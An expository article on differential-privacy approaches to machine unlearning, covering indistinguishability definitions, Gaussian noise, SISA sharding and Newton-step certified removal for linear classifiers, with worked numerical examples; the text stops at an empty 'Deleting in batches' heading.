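# Differential-Privacy Approaches to Machine Unlearning: Indistinguishability Guarantees, Curvature-Shaped Noise and the Cost in Accuracy

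## What deleting data from a trained model involves

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without training it again from scratch. The data to be removed are called the forget set, and the remaining data are the retain set. The standard of comparison is the retrained model, the one that training from scratch on the retain set alone would produce. One family of methods bases its guarantee on differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a published result can reveal about any single record used to produce it. These methods adjust the model and add random noise, with a proof that the result is statistically almost the same as retraining. The main practical question about this approach is how much the noise reduces the model's accuracy.

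Demand for removal comes partly from law. Under Article 17 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), a person can require an organisation to erase personal data about them on any of six grounds, including when they have withdrawn consent and no other legal basis remains, or when the organisation processed the data unlawfully. The article makes exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal claims, and research that erasure would seriously impair, and it does not mention trained models.

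Developers also have their own reasons to delete data. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, list copyrighted examples and poisoned ones, which an attacker has planted to corrupt the model. The criterion for success depends on why the data is being deleted. Someone who wants a medical record removed cares whether anyone can still detect it, while the main concern with a poisoned example is how the model behaves, and detection hardly matters. Retraining from scratch is the gold standard in both cases, but it often takes too much computation.

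Deleting a stored training record does not change a model already trained on it. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) gives a simple example. A company with 25 employees announces that their average salary is $500,000. It then hires a 26th, Rick, and announces a new average of $505,000. Readers can calculate that Rick earns 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000. Shredding Rick's payroll file would not hide his salary, because the published average already includes it. Correcting the average exactly can also expose his salary. If Rick leaves and the company goes back to announcing $500,000, a reader who kept the old figure can do the same subtraction. Heinzler and colleagues warn that someone who has the versions of a model from before and after a deletion can similarly compare them and recover information about the data.

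### Weights, loss and curvature

The average salary is a model with one weight. A weight is a number that training adjusts, and large neural networks have billions of them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model fits its data, averaged over the records. For one employee, let the loss be ½(w − x)², where w is the weight and x is the salary, both in thousands of dollars. The average of this loss over all 26 employees is a parabola in w, and its lowest point is at the mean salary, 505.

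The gradient is the slope of the loss. It is zero at the minimum, since otherwise a small move would lower the loss further. Each record contributes its own gradient, w − x, and at w = 505 the 26 contributions cancel. Rick's is 505 − 630 = −125. Without Rick's record, the other 25 contributions add up to 125, so the average slope at 505 is now 5. How far the weight has to move depends on the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Here the curvature is 1 everywhere, so dividing the slope by the curvature gives the exact distance, 5. Lowering the weight by 5 gives 500, the same weight as the retrained model.

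That worked exactly because this loss is a parabola. For other losses a parabola is only an approximation. The second-order Taylor approximation takes the value, slope and curvature at one point w and extrapolates to a point a step s away:

L(w + s) ≈ L(w) + L′(w)·s + ½·L″(w)·s²

The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−w)), is common in classification and shows how the approximation's accuracy depends on the length of the step. At w = 0, the loss is 0.693, its slope is −0.5 and its curvature is 0.25. For a step of 1, the approximation gives 0.318 and the true loss is 0.313, but for a step of 4, it gives 0.693 and the true loss is 0.018. The approximation leaves out changes in the curvature, which dominate over a long step.

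The logistic loss also slopes downward for ever, flattening as it goes, so it has no minimum. Strong convexity rules this out. A loss is strongly convex if it curves upward by at least some fixed amount λ > 0 in every direction at every point, and it then has exactly one minimum. The usual way to make a loss that never curves downward strongly convex is regularisation, which adds a penalty such as ½λw². This penalty pulls the weights towards zero and adds λ to the curvature everywhere. Under strong convexity, the distance from any point to the minimum is at most the size of the gradient at that point divided by λ. The gradient left over after a deletion therefore gives a bound on the distance to the retrained model, without the need to find that model.

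With two weights, the gradient is a pair of slopes and the curvature is a 2×2 matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian. Take the loss ½(100·w₁² + w₂²), a long, narrow valley with its minimum at zero. Its Hessian has 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The zeros mean that moving along one weight doesn't change the slope along the other, which is rarely true in real models. A step of 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5 along w₁ and by 0.005 along w₂. A leftover gradient of size 1 means the minimum is 0.01 away when the gradient points along w₁ and 1 away when it points along w₂. A small gradient can therefore mean a large distance where the loss is flat, so a bound on that distance from strong convexity has to use the curvature in the flattest direction.

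The Taylor formula has the same form with many weights: L(w + s) ≈ L(w) + gᵀs + ½·sᵀHs, where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. It is harder to use, though, because the Hessian for a million weights has a trillion entries. The loss of a deep network is also not convex, so it can curve downward in some directions and have many minima.

Whatever update a method makes, the updated weights usually still differ from the retrained ones. This difference is called the residual, and the noise is meant to hide it.

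### Telling two distributions apart

Membership inference tests whether a record has left a trace in a model. An attacker who has the record and some access to the model tries to decide whether the record was in the training data. The answer can itself be sensitive. If the training data came from patients with a certain disease, membership reveals the diagnosis.

The early attacks worked well. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained "shadow" models to imitate the target, using data whose membership they knew. They then used these models to train a classifier to distinguish a model's outputs on records in its training set from its outputs on other records. The median accuracy was 94% against models that Google's service had trained on 10,000 retail records, and 74% against those trained by Amazon's. A much cruder attack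 uses only the loss. Training lowers the loss on training examples, so a low loss suggests membership, as *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) explains.

Membership inference can also succeed against models that generalise well. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) attributes successful attacks to a record's unique influence, an effect on the outputs that no other likely record would have had. Large language models have proved harder targets. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known attacks on models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. It beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. (AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so random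 guessing scores 0.5.) This result does not limit what a better attack could do, and setting such a limit requires a guarantee that covers every attack.

Differential privacy is such a guarantee. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, stress that it is a definition and not an algorithm, so many different algorithms can meet it. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and every set E of possible outputs,

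Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

The inequality means that adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. The factor e^ε is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 for ε = 1. The datasets are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the algorithm's randomness. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, calls any two distributions (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if the inequality holds between them in both directions. Certified unlearning requires this relation between the unlearned model and a reference based on retraining.

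Vadhan describes the slack δ as an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as publishing the data in the clear. Suppose an algorithm picks one record at random from 100,000 and publishes it. Changing one record alters the output with probability 1/100,000, so the algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁵, even though it exposes someone every time it runs. δ should therefore be far smaller than one over the number of records.

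The definition can also be stated as a limit on how well an attacker can tell which dataset produced an output. Suppose the attacker sees the output and must decide whether the dataset was S, which contains Alice, or S′, which does not. The attacker chooses a test with a false-alarm rate of α, the chance of concluding that Alice is absent when she is present. As Dong, Roth and Su (2019) explain in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, the test's power, or its chance of detecting a real absence, is then at most e^ε·α + δ, compared with α for a blind guess. With 5% false alarms, the limit on power is about 5.5% for ε = 0.1 and about 13.6% for ε = 1. For ε = 3 it exceeds 100%, so the bound excludes nothing at that false-alarm rate, but an attacker who accepts only 0.1% false alarms is still limited to a power of about 2%. The bound applies to any test, regardless of the attacker's computing power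 or side information. The converse also holds, and *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) sets out the exact equivalence between (ε, δ)-differential privacy and a limit on a test's two error rates.

Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from learning general facts. Dwork and Roth discuss a smoker whose insurer raises the premium after a study has linked smoking to cancer. The study may have harmed the smoker, but it would have reached the same conclusion without that person's record, so this is not a leak under differential privacy. Similarly, unlearning that takes retraining as its standard leaves in the model whatever can be learned from the retain set alone.

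### Later computation and larger groups

Differential privacy is immune to post-processing, which means that no later computation can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the protected data again. This holds because any set of final results corresponds to the set of intermediate outputs that lead to it, and the inequality already holds for every set of intermediate outputs. A company can compress a certified model, copy it or let the public query it, and an attacker can run any analysis on it, without changing ε or δ. In unlearning, further training on the retain set therefore preserves the guarantee, provided the retrained reference model receives the same further training.

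The other property, group privacy, covers several records at once. If an algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private for one record, then by the lemma in Vadhan's tutorial its outputs on two datasets that differ in k records are (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ)-indistinguishable. The proof changes one record at a time and applies the inequality at each step, which multiplies the factors and adds to the slack. The guarantee weakens quickly as k grows. Starting from ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, five records give ε = 5 and a slack of about 0.007. At ten records the slack is above 2, so the bound guarantees nothing, since no probability exceeds 1.

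Heinzler and colleagues observe that a model trained with differential privacy already satisfies the unlearning guarantee for any single record, without any update, and that group privacy extends this to more records. However, training must add enough noise to cover every record in advance, most of which nobody will ever ask to delete.

### Sensitivity, noise and dimension

The amount of noise needed depends on sensitivity, the largest change in an algorithm's output that a permitted change in the data can cause. Suppose salaries lie between zero and $1 million. Changing one salary out of 26 moves the average by at most $1 million / 26, or about $38,500. With 26,000 employees, it moves the average by at most about $38.

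The Gaussian mechanism computes the output and adds independent random noise from a bell curve to each of its numbers. If Δ is the sensitivity, measured as straight-line distance over all the numbers together, the standard deviation of the noise is

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, for ε up to 1.

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the multiplier on Δ is √(2 × 11.74), or about 4.84. For the company of 26, the noise is about $186,000 on an average of $505,000, which makes the figure close to worthless, but for the company of 26,000 it is only $186, which is negligible. The slack δ cannot be zero here, because the ratio between the heights of two shifted bell curves grows without limit in the tails.

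The restriction on ε matters. Balle and Wang (2018) proved in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* that for large ε the noise must be at least Δ/√(2ε), which shrinks more slowly than the classical formula as ε grows. At ε = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives 0.048Δ, but at least 0.071Δ is needed. A certificate that uses the classical formula with a large ε may therefore be false.

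The same reasoning applies to a model's weights in place of salaries. If the straight-line distance between the unlearned and retrained models, measured over all their weights, is at most 0.01, then hiding this gap with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.048 to each weight.

The noise then hides the gap well, since it is almost five times as large as the gap along the line joining the two models. In Dong and colleagues' framework, an attacker must use a single draw to tell a standard bell curve from one shifted by 0.21. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best possible test detects the shift about 7.5% of the time, below the 13.6% that the definition allows.

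Only the line between the two models needs noise, but a sensitivity bound limits the distance between them without giving the direction. The mechanism therefore adds isotropic noise, which has the same scale σ in every direction. The noise per weight does not depend on the number of weights, d, but the length of the whole noise vector grows to about σ√d because the squared errors add up. With σ = 0.048 and a million weights, that length is about 48, to cover a gap of 0.01. If each weight is around 0.05 in size, the weight vector has a length of about 50, so the noise is about as large as the model itself.

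The Taylor approximation gives a rough estimate of how much the noise raises the loss. Near a minimum the gradient is zero, so random noise raises the loss on average by ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If the average curvature is just 0.001, the sum over a million weights is 1,000, and the expected increase is ½ × 0.00235 × 1,000, or about 1.17. A classifier that spreads its guesses evenly over ten classes has a loss of 2.30. A noise vector of length 48 may well lie outside the range where the approximation holds, so 1.17 only indicates the scale. Nearly all the damage comes from the noise added to hide the residual, which by itself would have done almost no harm. Even in a direction with curvature 100, a shift of 0.01 raises the loss by 0.005.

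Balle and Wang reduced the required noise somewhat by replacing the classical formula with an exact condition on σ, which holds for every ε and is solved numerically. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this lowers the multiplier from 4.84 to about 3.73 and the length of the noise from 48 to about 37. They also used post-processing to reduce the error. Because the distribution of the noise is public, one can shrink the noisy weights towards zero and remove part of the error without weakening the guarantee. If the true weights are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best shrinkage roughly halves the squared error.

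These savings are small when the noise is several thousand times as large as the gap. Under the classical formula, reducing the noise to length 1 over a million weights requires a residual of about 0.0002, fifty times smaller than in the example. The other option is to change how the noise is distributed across directions. In the valley with curvatures 100 and 1, noise of a given size raises the loss a hundred times as much along w₁ as along w₂, yet isotropic noise is equally large in both directions.

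## 2015 to 2020: defining unlearning as indistinguishability from retraining

An update that reproduces the retrained model exactly needs no noise, because it leaves no residual. The correction to the average salary was one such update. An average depends on the data only through a sum and a count, and subtracting Rick's salary from the sum undoes his contribution. Early work on unlearning tried to make exact updates possible for larger models.

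### Exact deletion and its costs

Cao and Yang (2015) introduced the term "machine unlearning" in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They rewrite a learning algorithm so that it uses the training data only through a small number of sums, which the provider stores with the model. Each record contributes one term to each sum. To delete a record, the provider subtracts its terms and recomputes the model from the new totals. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, deletion took less than a second, while retraining took over a day.

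The provider has to know which sums to store before training begins, which is a serious restriction for neural networks. Each training step computes a gradient at weights that depend on all the earlier steps, so removing one record changes every later sum. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that the resulting model can then differ arbitrarily from a retrained one unless the steps are few.

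Neural network training is also random because it usually starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same records give different models. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) therefore defined deletion as exact when the updated model has the same probability distribution as a model retrained without the record. Retraining always meets this definition, so the challenge is to find a faster method that also meets it.

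They managed this for k-means, an algorithm that sorts records into k clusters and represents each cluster by the average of its members. One of their two versions rounds these averages to a randomly placed grid at every iteration. Deleting one record from a large cluster barely moves the average, so the rounded value usually stays the same. The provider checks this against saved intermediate results and retrains only if a rounded value has changed. The other version splits the data at random into many small subsets, clusters each one, and then clusters the results, so a deletion requires redoing only one subset and the final merge.

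Over 1,000 deletions on each of six datasets, rounding was 2 to 584 times as fast as retraining, and splitting 13 to 71 times as fast. Rounding gave the smallest speedup on images with 784 pixels, because a change in any coordinate forces retraining. On the smallest dataset, rounding raised the clustering loss by 16% and splitting by 44%. On the other five, neither raised it by more than 12%.

Bourtoule and colleagues applied the idea of splitting the training data to neural networks. Their method, SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, Aggregated), divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions, most simply by majority vote. Deleting a record requires retraining only the model whose shard held it. SISA also adds each shard's data to training in slices and saves the model's weights before each new slice, so retraining can resume from the last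 save made before the record was added.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletions from a dataset of purchases 4.6 times as fast as full retraining, and lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19 points. Starting from a network already trained on other data cut that loss to about 2 points. The speed-ups are modest because scattered requests soon reach most of the shards. On average, eight random requests hit about seven of 20 shards, and 39 hit about 17. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) builds on the design to remove whole classes from a neural network.

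Exact unlearning is always defined relative to a training algorithm. In SISA, the retrained model is a collection of small models, so the accuracy is already lost before anyone requests a deletion. The guarantee for split k-means also requires that deletion requests not depend on how the algorithm split the data. Someone who could see the split might delete records from only one of the small problems, and the problem sizes would then no longer look like those of a fresh random split.

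### The definition of certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relaxed equality to near-equality, using the inequality from differential privacy. Let A be the training algorithm, S the dataset, x the record to delete and S∖x the retain set. The unlearning algorithm U receives the trained model, the dataset and x. It performs (ε, δ)-certified removal for A if, for every dataset S, every record x in it and every set E of possible models,

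Pr[U(A(S), S, x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S∖x) ∈ E] + δ

Pr[A(S∖x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(S), S, x) ∈ E] + δ

Setting ε and δ to zero gives exact deletion again.

Indistinguishability requires a bound in both directions. Ginart and colleagues had sketched a relaxation that limits only how much more likely an outcome can be after unlearning than after retraining. Under this relaxation, some models could arise from retraining alone, and an observer who saw one would know that the provider had retrained from scratch.

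The definition also requires the training algorithm to be random, except where unlearning is exact. Suppose that A always produces the same weights w* from S∖x, and let E contain every model except w*. Retraining never produces a model in E, so unlearning may produce one with probability at most δ. Unlearning must then return exactly w* with probability at least 1 − δ. Adding noise only after a deletion therefore can't satisfy the definition, and Guo and colleagues add theirs during the original training.

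### Why nearby weights can reveal a record

Guo and colleagues use a small regression problem to show that a simpler standard, requiring only that the unlearned weights be close to the retrained ones, is not enough. *Machine Unlearning*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), lists the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights among the common measures of success.

Their dataset has d records. The input of record i is the basis vector eᵢ, a list of d numbers with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and its target is the number i. A linear regression multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results, so its prediction for record i is the weight wᵢ, which no other record affects. If training includes a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, wᵢ ends up non-zero when record i is in the data and exactly zero when it is not. The same happens without a penalty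 if the weights start at zero.

A model trained on three records, with a loss of ½(wᵢ − i)² for record i and a penalty of ½ · 0.1 · wᵢ² on each weight, has weights of about 0.91, 1.82 and 2.73. Retraining without the third record gives 0.91, 1.82 and 0. If an approximate deletion gives 0.91, 1.82 and 0.001, the weights are only 0.001 away from the retrained ones, but anyone who sees the third weight can tell that the third record was in the data. Any nonzero third weight, however small, would reveal this.

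Noise solves the problem if it is added to both models. For a gap of 0.001, the Gaussian formula gives a noise standard deviation of about 0.005 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The third weight is then non-zero whether or not the record was ever in the training data, and the noise is usually larger than the residual.

In most models no single weight reveals so much, but the gradient can. At the retrained weights, the gradient of the loss on the retain set is zero. An attacker who has the retain set can compute that gradient at the unlearned weights, and Guo and colleagues warn that if it isn't zero, its direction may leak information about the deleted record.

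### How certified removal relates to differential privacy

A differentially private model already meets both of the inequalities above, so the unlearning algorithm can return it unchanged. Heinzler and colleagues call a method passive if it leaves the model unchanged and active if it first moves the model towards the retrained one. A provider who uses a passive method releases only one model, so an attacker has no second version to compare it with. Certified removal does not rule out such comparisons, because it constrains only the updated model. Even the exact correction that exposed Rick's salary satisfies this condition with ε = 0.

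Ginart and colleagues pointed out that using differential privacy this way requires the provider to decide during training how many deletions the noise should cover. They also noted that differential privacy doesn't hide the number of records, and that the chosen limit could reveal something about the dataset's size or how many deletions the model has already undergone.

Differential privacy is sufficient but not necessary for certified removal. Guo and colleagues' counterexample is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training records and gives each new example the label of the closest one. Erasing a stored record produces exactly the retrained model, so ε = 0. However, the model is not differentially private, because it still contains all the other records in the clear. Certified removal protects only the people who have asked for deletion.

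Differential privacy and certified removal differ most clearly at ε = δ = 0. A differentially private algorithm must then produce the same output distribution whatever the data, so it can't learn anything. Certified removal compares two models that both reflect the same retain set, so it allows learning even at ε = 0, which retraining achieves. Bourtoule and colleagues rejected differential privacy as a form of unlearning because a deleted record could still have some influence at any useful value of ε. They also objected that Guo and colleagues' certified removal guarantee is only probabilistic.

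Guo and colleagues place retraining and differential privacy at the two ends of a range. Retraining needs no noise, but every deletion requires a full training run. Differential privacy requires no further computation when a record is deleted, but the noise has to mask the entire influence of any record. Methods between the two update the model to remove most of a record's influence and add noise to mask the rest. In the company of 26, where one salary could shift the average by up to $38,500, the noise came to about $186,000. An update that always removed 99% of a record's influence would leave a shift of at most $385, which noise of about $1,860 would mask.

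### Forgetting as a divergence

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, defined forgetting for deep networks with a different measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over weights, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = average of ln(P(w)/Q(w)), with w drawn from P.

P is the distribution of the unlearned weights, and Q is the distribution of the weights of a reference model trained without the forget set. The divergence between them is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

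Their starting point is an attacker who computes some readout f from the weights. It could be the loss on one record, the verdict of a membership test or anything else. The provider can't know which readout an attacker will choose, but Golatkar and colleagues prove that for every f,

KL(f(w) under P ‖ f(w) under Q) ≤ KL(P ‖ Q).

A readout can shrink the difference between P and Q by giving the same answer for different models, but it cannot increase it. A small divergence between the weight distributions therefore limits how well any attack can tell them apart, including attacks that only query the model. Differential privacy has the same property, called immunity to post-processing.

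The divergence also limits how much an attacker can learn about the forget set. Let Y be any attribute of the forget set, such as whether it contains a certain person. A readout can give no more information about Y than the divergence averaged over the possible forget sets. If the person is equally likely to be in or out, determining Y with certainty requires ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information. With an average divergence of 0.02, any readout provides at most about 3% of that amount.

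Because KL divergence is an average, it is less sensitive to rare failures than the (ε, δ) definition. For example, one unlearning run in a thousand might produce a model that exposes the deleted record, while retraining would produce such a model once in a billion runs. If the two procedures otherwise behave alike, the divergence is only about 0.013. Certified removal with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would limit the probability of such a model to about one in 100,000. However, if two distributions are (ε, 0)-indistinguishable, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities never exceeds ε, so the divergence cannot either.

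### What the unlearned model is compared with

Golatkar and colleagues leave the choice of reference fairly open. The reference is what the provider would get by retraining on the retain set and then applying a certifying function C to the weights. C can be any function, including a random one, that does not depend on the forget set. Without this restriction, C could discard the retrained weights and train a new model on the full dataset, and an unlearning algorithm that did nothing would match the reference.

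Plain retraining is the case in which C leaves the weights unchanged. Ginart, Bourtoule, Guo and their colleagues all use this reference, and it supports the strongest claim, that the released model is nearly indistinguishable from the one the provider's normal training would have produced without the record. The guarantee also covers accuracy, since the models with accuracy below 80% are one possible set E. If retraining would fall below 80% with probability 1%, unlearning does so with probability at most about 2.7% at ε = 1. Unless unlearning is exact, however, the original training has to be random enough to hide the residual, which lowers accuracy even if nobody requests a deletion.

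Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, avoid this drawback by changing the reference to the result of retraining on the retain set and then running the unlearning algorithm with an empty request. C is then the unlearning algorithm, including its noise. Training can be deterministic, and the provider adds noise only when the unlearning algorithm runs. The provider can claim that nobody can tell from the algorithm's output whether the record was deleted or was never in the training data.

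This claim has two limits. If the provider releases its original model without noise and adds noise at the first deletion, the noise can reveal that the algorithm has run. The provider can prevent this by also running the algorithm with an empty request on every newly trained model, but that brings back the loss of accuracy that the change of reference was meant to avoid. The comparison also covers only the released weights. It leaves out the summary statistics of the data that Sekhari and colleagues let the algorithm keep, whereas Ginart and colleagues count such stored information as part of the model.

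Matching this reference also does not guarantee a useful model. An unlearning algorithm that always returns the same fixed weights satisfies the definition with ε = 0, because the reference returns them too. Sekhari and colleagues therefore limit the loss on new data separately.

An arbitrary certifying function lets the provider choose the noise on both sides of the comparison and make it larger in directions where it does little harm to accuracy. However, the provider can then claim only that the weights reveal almost nothing about the forget set beyond what the retain set would reveal. Fixed weights that don't depend on the data also pass this test, so Golatkar and colleagues minimise the loss on the retain set plus a multiple of the divergence.

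## 2019 to 2020: a Newton step with noise for linear classifiers

Guo and colleagues apply their definition to linear classifiers. During training, the provider adds a random term to the loss. At each deletion, the provider updates the weights with a Newton step, which moves them to the minimum of a local quadratic approximation of the loss. The result usually differs slightly from the retrained model, so the provider adds a bound on the error to a running total. Once the total is too large for the random term to hide, the provider retrains from scratch and resets the total to zero.

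A linear classifier multiplies each number in an input x by a weight and adds up the products. The sign of the resulting score, w·x, decides the class. Logistic regression trains such a classifier with the logistic loss, which is small for a record whose score is far on the correct side of zero.

### The update

Training minimises

L(w) = Σ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + ½λn‖w‖² + b·w

The first term adds up the loss over n records with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ. Using a sum instead of an average multiplies the gradients and curvatures by n. The second term penalises the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, and makes the loss strongly convex. In the third term, b is a list of random numbers, one per weight, which the provider draws once from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. This term tilts the loss surface in a random direction.

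At the minimum, all the gradients cancel. Deleting a record takes away its contribution Δ, which is the gradient of its loss plus its share of the penalty, λw. The gradient on the retain set is therefore −Δ. If H is the Hessian on the retain set, the Newton step gives

new weights = w + H⁻¹Δ

For Rick's salary, Δ is −125 and H is 25, so the update is the same exact correction as before, −125/25 = −5.

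Statisticians have long used a close relative of this formula, the influence function, to find the records on which a fitted model depends most. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used it to trace the predictions of machine-learning models back to individual training examples. The influence function is the rate at which the weights change as one record starts to count for less in the loss. Extrapolating that rate to complete removal gives H⁻¹Δ again, but with the record still included in H. For Rick, this means dividing by 26 instead of 25, which gives an average of 500.19, or $192 too much.

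In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) analysed logistic regression on normally distributed inputs. They proved that the Newton step is much more accurate than the influence function when the model has many more weights than there are records to delete. The influence function takes less compute when comparing many possible deletions, because it uses the same inverse Hessian for all of them, while the Newton step needs a new one each time.

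### What the step leaves behind

Let s = H⁻¹Δ be the step. The gradient on the retain set starts at −Δ. If the Hessian is constant along the step, the gradient changes by Hs = Δ and ends at exactly zero. This happens in least-squares regression, where the squared-error loss has the same curvature at all weights. The update then reproduces the retrained model, so ε is 0 and training needs no random term.

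For other losses, the Hessian changes along the way. If H̄ is its average over the step, the gradient at the new weights is

leftover gradient = (H̄ − H)·s

This is the residual, measured as a gradient. It comes entirely from the change in curvature, which the quadratic approximation ignores.

To bound the leftover gradient, Guo and colleagues assume that every input has length at most 1, that the gradient of each record's loss has length at most C, and that the second derivative of ℓ changes at a rate of at most γ as the score changes. Moving the weights by s changes each retained record's score by at most ‖s‖, and therefore the second derivative of its loss with respect to the score by at most γ‖s‖. Across n − 1 records, the Hessian changes by at most γ(n − 1)‖s‖. The leftover gradient is at most this change times the length of the step, or γ(n − 1)‖s‖².

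The penalty limits the length of the step. It contributes a curvature of λ(n − 1) in every direction, so ‖s‖ is at most ‖Δ‖ / (λ(n − 1)). And ‖Δ‖ is at most 2C. The record's own loss accounts for up to C. Its share of the penalty accounts for up to C as well, because at the minimum the penalty balances the average gradient of the losses (apart from a small contribution from b). Together, these limits give the worst-case bound:

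‖leftover gradient‖ ≤ 4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

More data makes the bound smaller if λ stays fixed, but in practice λ seldom does. Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that the λ that gives the best accuracy on new data shrinks roughly as d/n, where d is the number of weights. Substituting this into the formula makes the bound proportional to n/d², so for fixed d it gets larger as the dataset grows.

### Hiding the leftover gradient

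Suppose the gradient at the updated weights is u. If b had been smaller by u, this gradient would be zero, so the updated model is exactly the one that retraining would have produced with b − u in place of b. An attacker who has the retain set can compute the gradient without the random term, but that is only u − b. As long as b is unknown and usually much larger than u, the attacker learns little about u.

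The condition for (ε, δ)-indistinguishability is almost the same as for the Gaussian mechanism:

‖u‖ ≤ σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

The right-hand side is the budget for the running total. Guo and colleagues also give a version with δ = 0, which draws b from a distribution with heavier tails and needs far more noise. Hiding a leftover gradient of length 1 at ε = 1 in a model with 784 weights requires b to have an average length of 784, compared with about 123 for the bell curve with δ = 10⁻⁴.

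The provider has to keep b secret but can discard it after training, because b appears in neither H nor Δ. It is absent from H because a linear term has no curvature, and from Δ because b belongs to no particular record.

Chaudhuri and Monteleoni proposed the random term in 2008 for differential privacy. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) compares it with the simpler method of adding noise to the finished weights. Because training minimises the tilted loss, b moves the weights by roughly −H⁻¹b, which is small in steep directions and large in flat ones. In the valley with curvatures 100 and 1, a tilt of size 1 along each weight moves w₁ by 0.01 and w₂ by 1, which raises the loss by 0.005 and 0.5 respectively. Adding noise of size 1 directly to w₁ would raise it by 50.

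Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2024), in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, found that the differential-privacy proofs for this technique had for a decade overlooked that b and the minimum depend on each other. In general, correcting this makes the guarantee depend on the number of weights. The problem is simpler when the loss depends on the weights only through a score, as it does for linear classifiers. Guo and colleagues' theorem assumes that the leftover gradient has a bound that does not depend on b.

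### How far the budget goes

After the first deletion, the weights are no longer exactly at a minimum. The second Newton step cancels the gradient of the second record, but it leaves the first leftover gradient in place and adds another. These leftover gradients could all point in the same direction, so the provider has to add up their bounds.

Take logistic regression with λ = 0.01 and n − 1 = 10,000. With inputs of length at most 1, C = 1 and γ = 1/4 are valid limits. Each deletion costs at most

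4 × ¼ × 1² / (0.01² × 10,000) = 1

With σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, c is about 4.39, so the budget is about 2.28. Two deletions bring the total to 2, and a third would bring it to 3, so the provider has to retrain.

That is little benefit for so much noise. A model left unchanged has a leftover gradient of length ‖Δ‖, which is at most 2, so the same budget would cover the first deletion with no update. Under the worst-case bound, the Newton step therefore allows only one extra deletion. Noise of σ = 10 is also enough to make a model of this kind differentially private. The standard theorem that Redberg and colleagues set out to improve requires σ to be only about 9.1 for the same ε and δ, if the penalty doesn't change with the number of records.

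Some of this comes from loose constants. The curvature of the logistic loss changes at a rate of at most about 0.096, well under 1/4. Averaging the change in the Hessian over the step, instead of using the largest change, then halves the bound. With both corrections, each deletion uses about 0.19, and the budget covers eleven deletions.

Guo and colleagues gained much more by computing a bound from the data. It is

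γ · ‖X‖ · ‖s‖ · ‖Xs‖

Here X is a matrix with one retained record per row, and ‖X‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Xs lists how much the step changes each retained record's score. The provider can calculate all of these once it has the step. In the example, ‖X‖ is at most 100. If the model gives a record's correct label a probability of 0.9, the gradient of that record's loss has length at most 0.1. Ignoring the penalty's share, the step has length at most 0.1/100 = 0.001, and Xs has length at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The deletion then uses at most ¼ × 100 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0025 of the budget, which allows about 900 such deletions.

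With the computed bound, the provider cannot know in advance how many deletions the model will support, because the bound depends on which records people ask to delete. *Certified Graph Unlearning* (2022), which extends the method to networks of linked records, explains that providers can therefore use the computed bound only if they can retrain occasionally. If they rule out retraining, they have to choose the noise from the worst-case bound and the expected number of requests.

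### Deleting in batches

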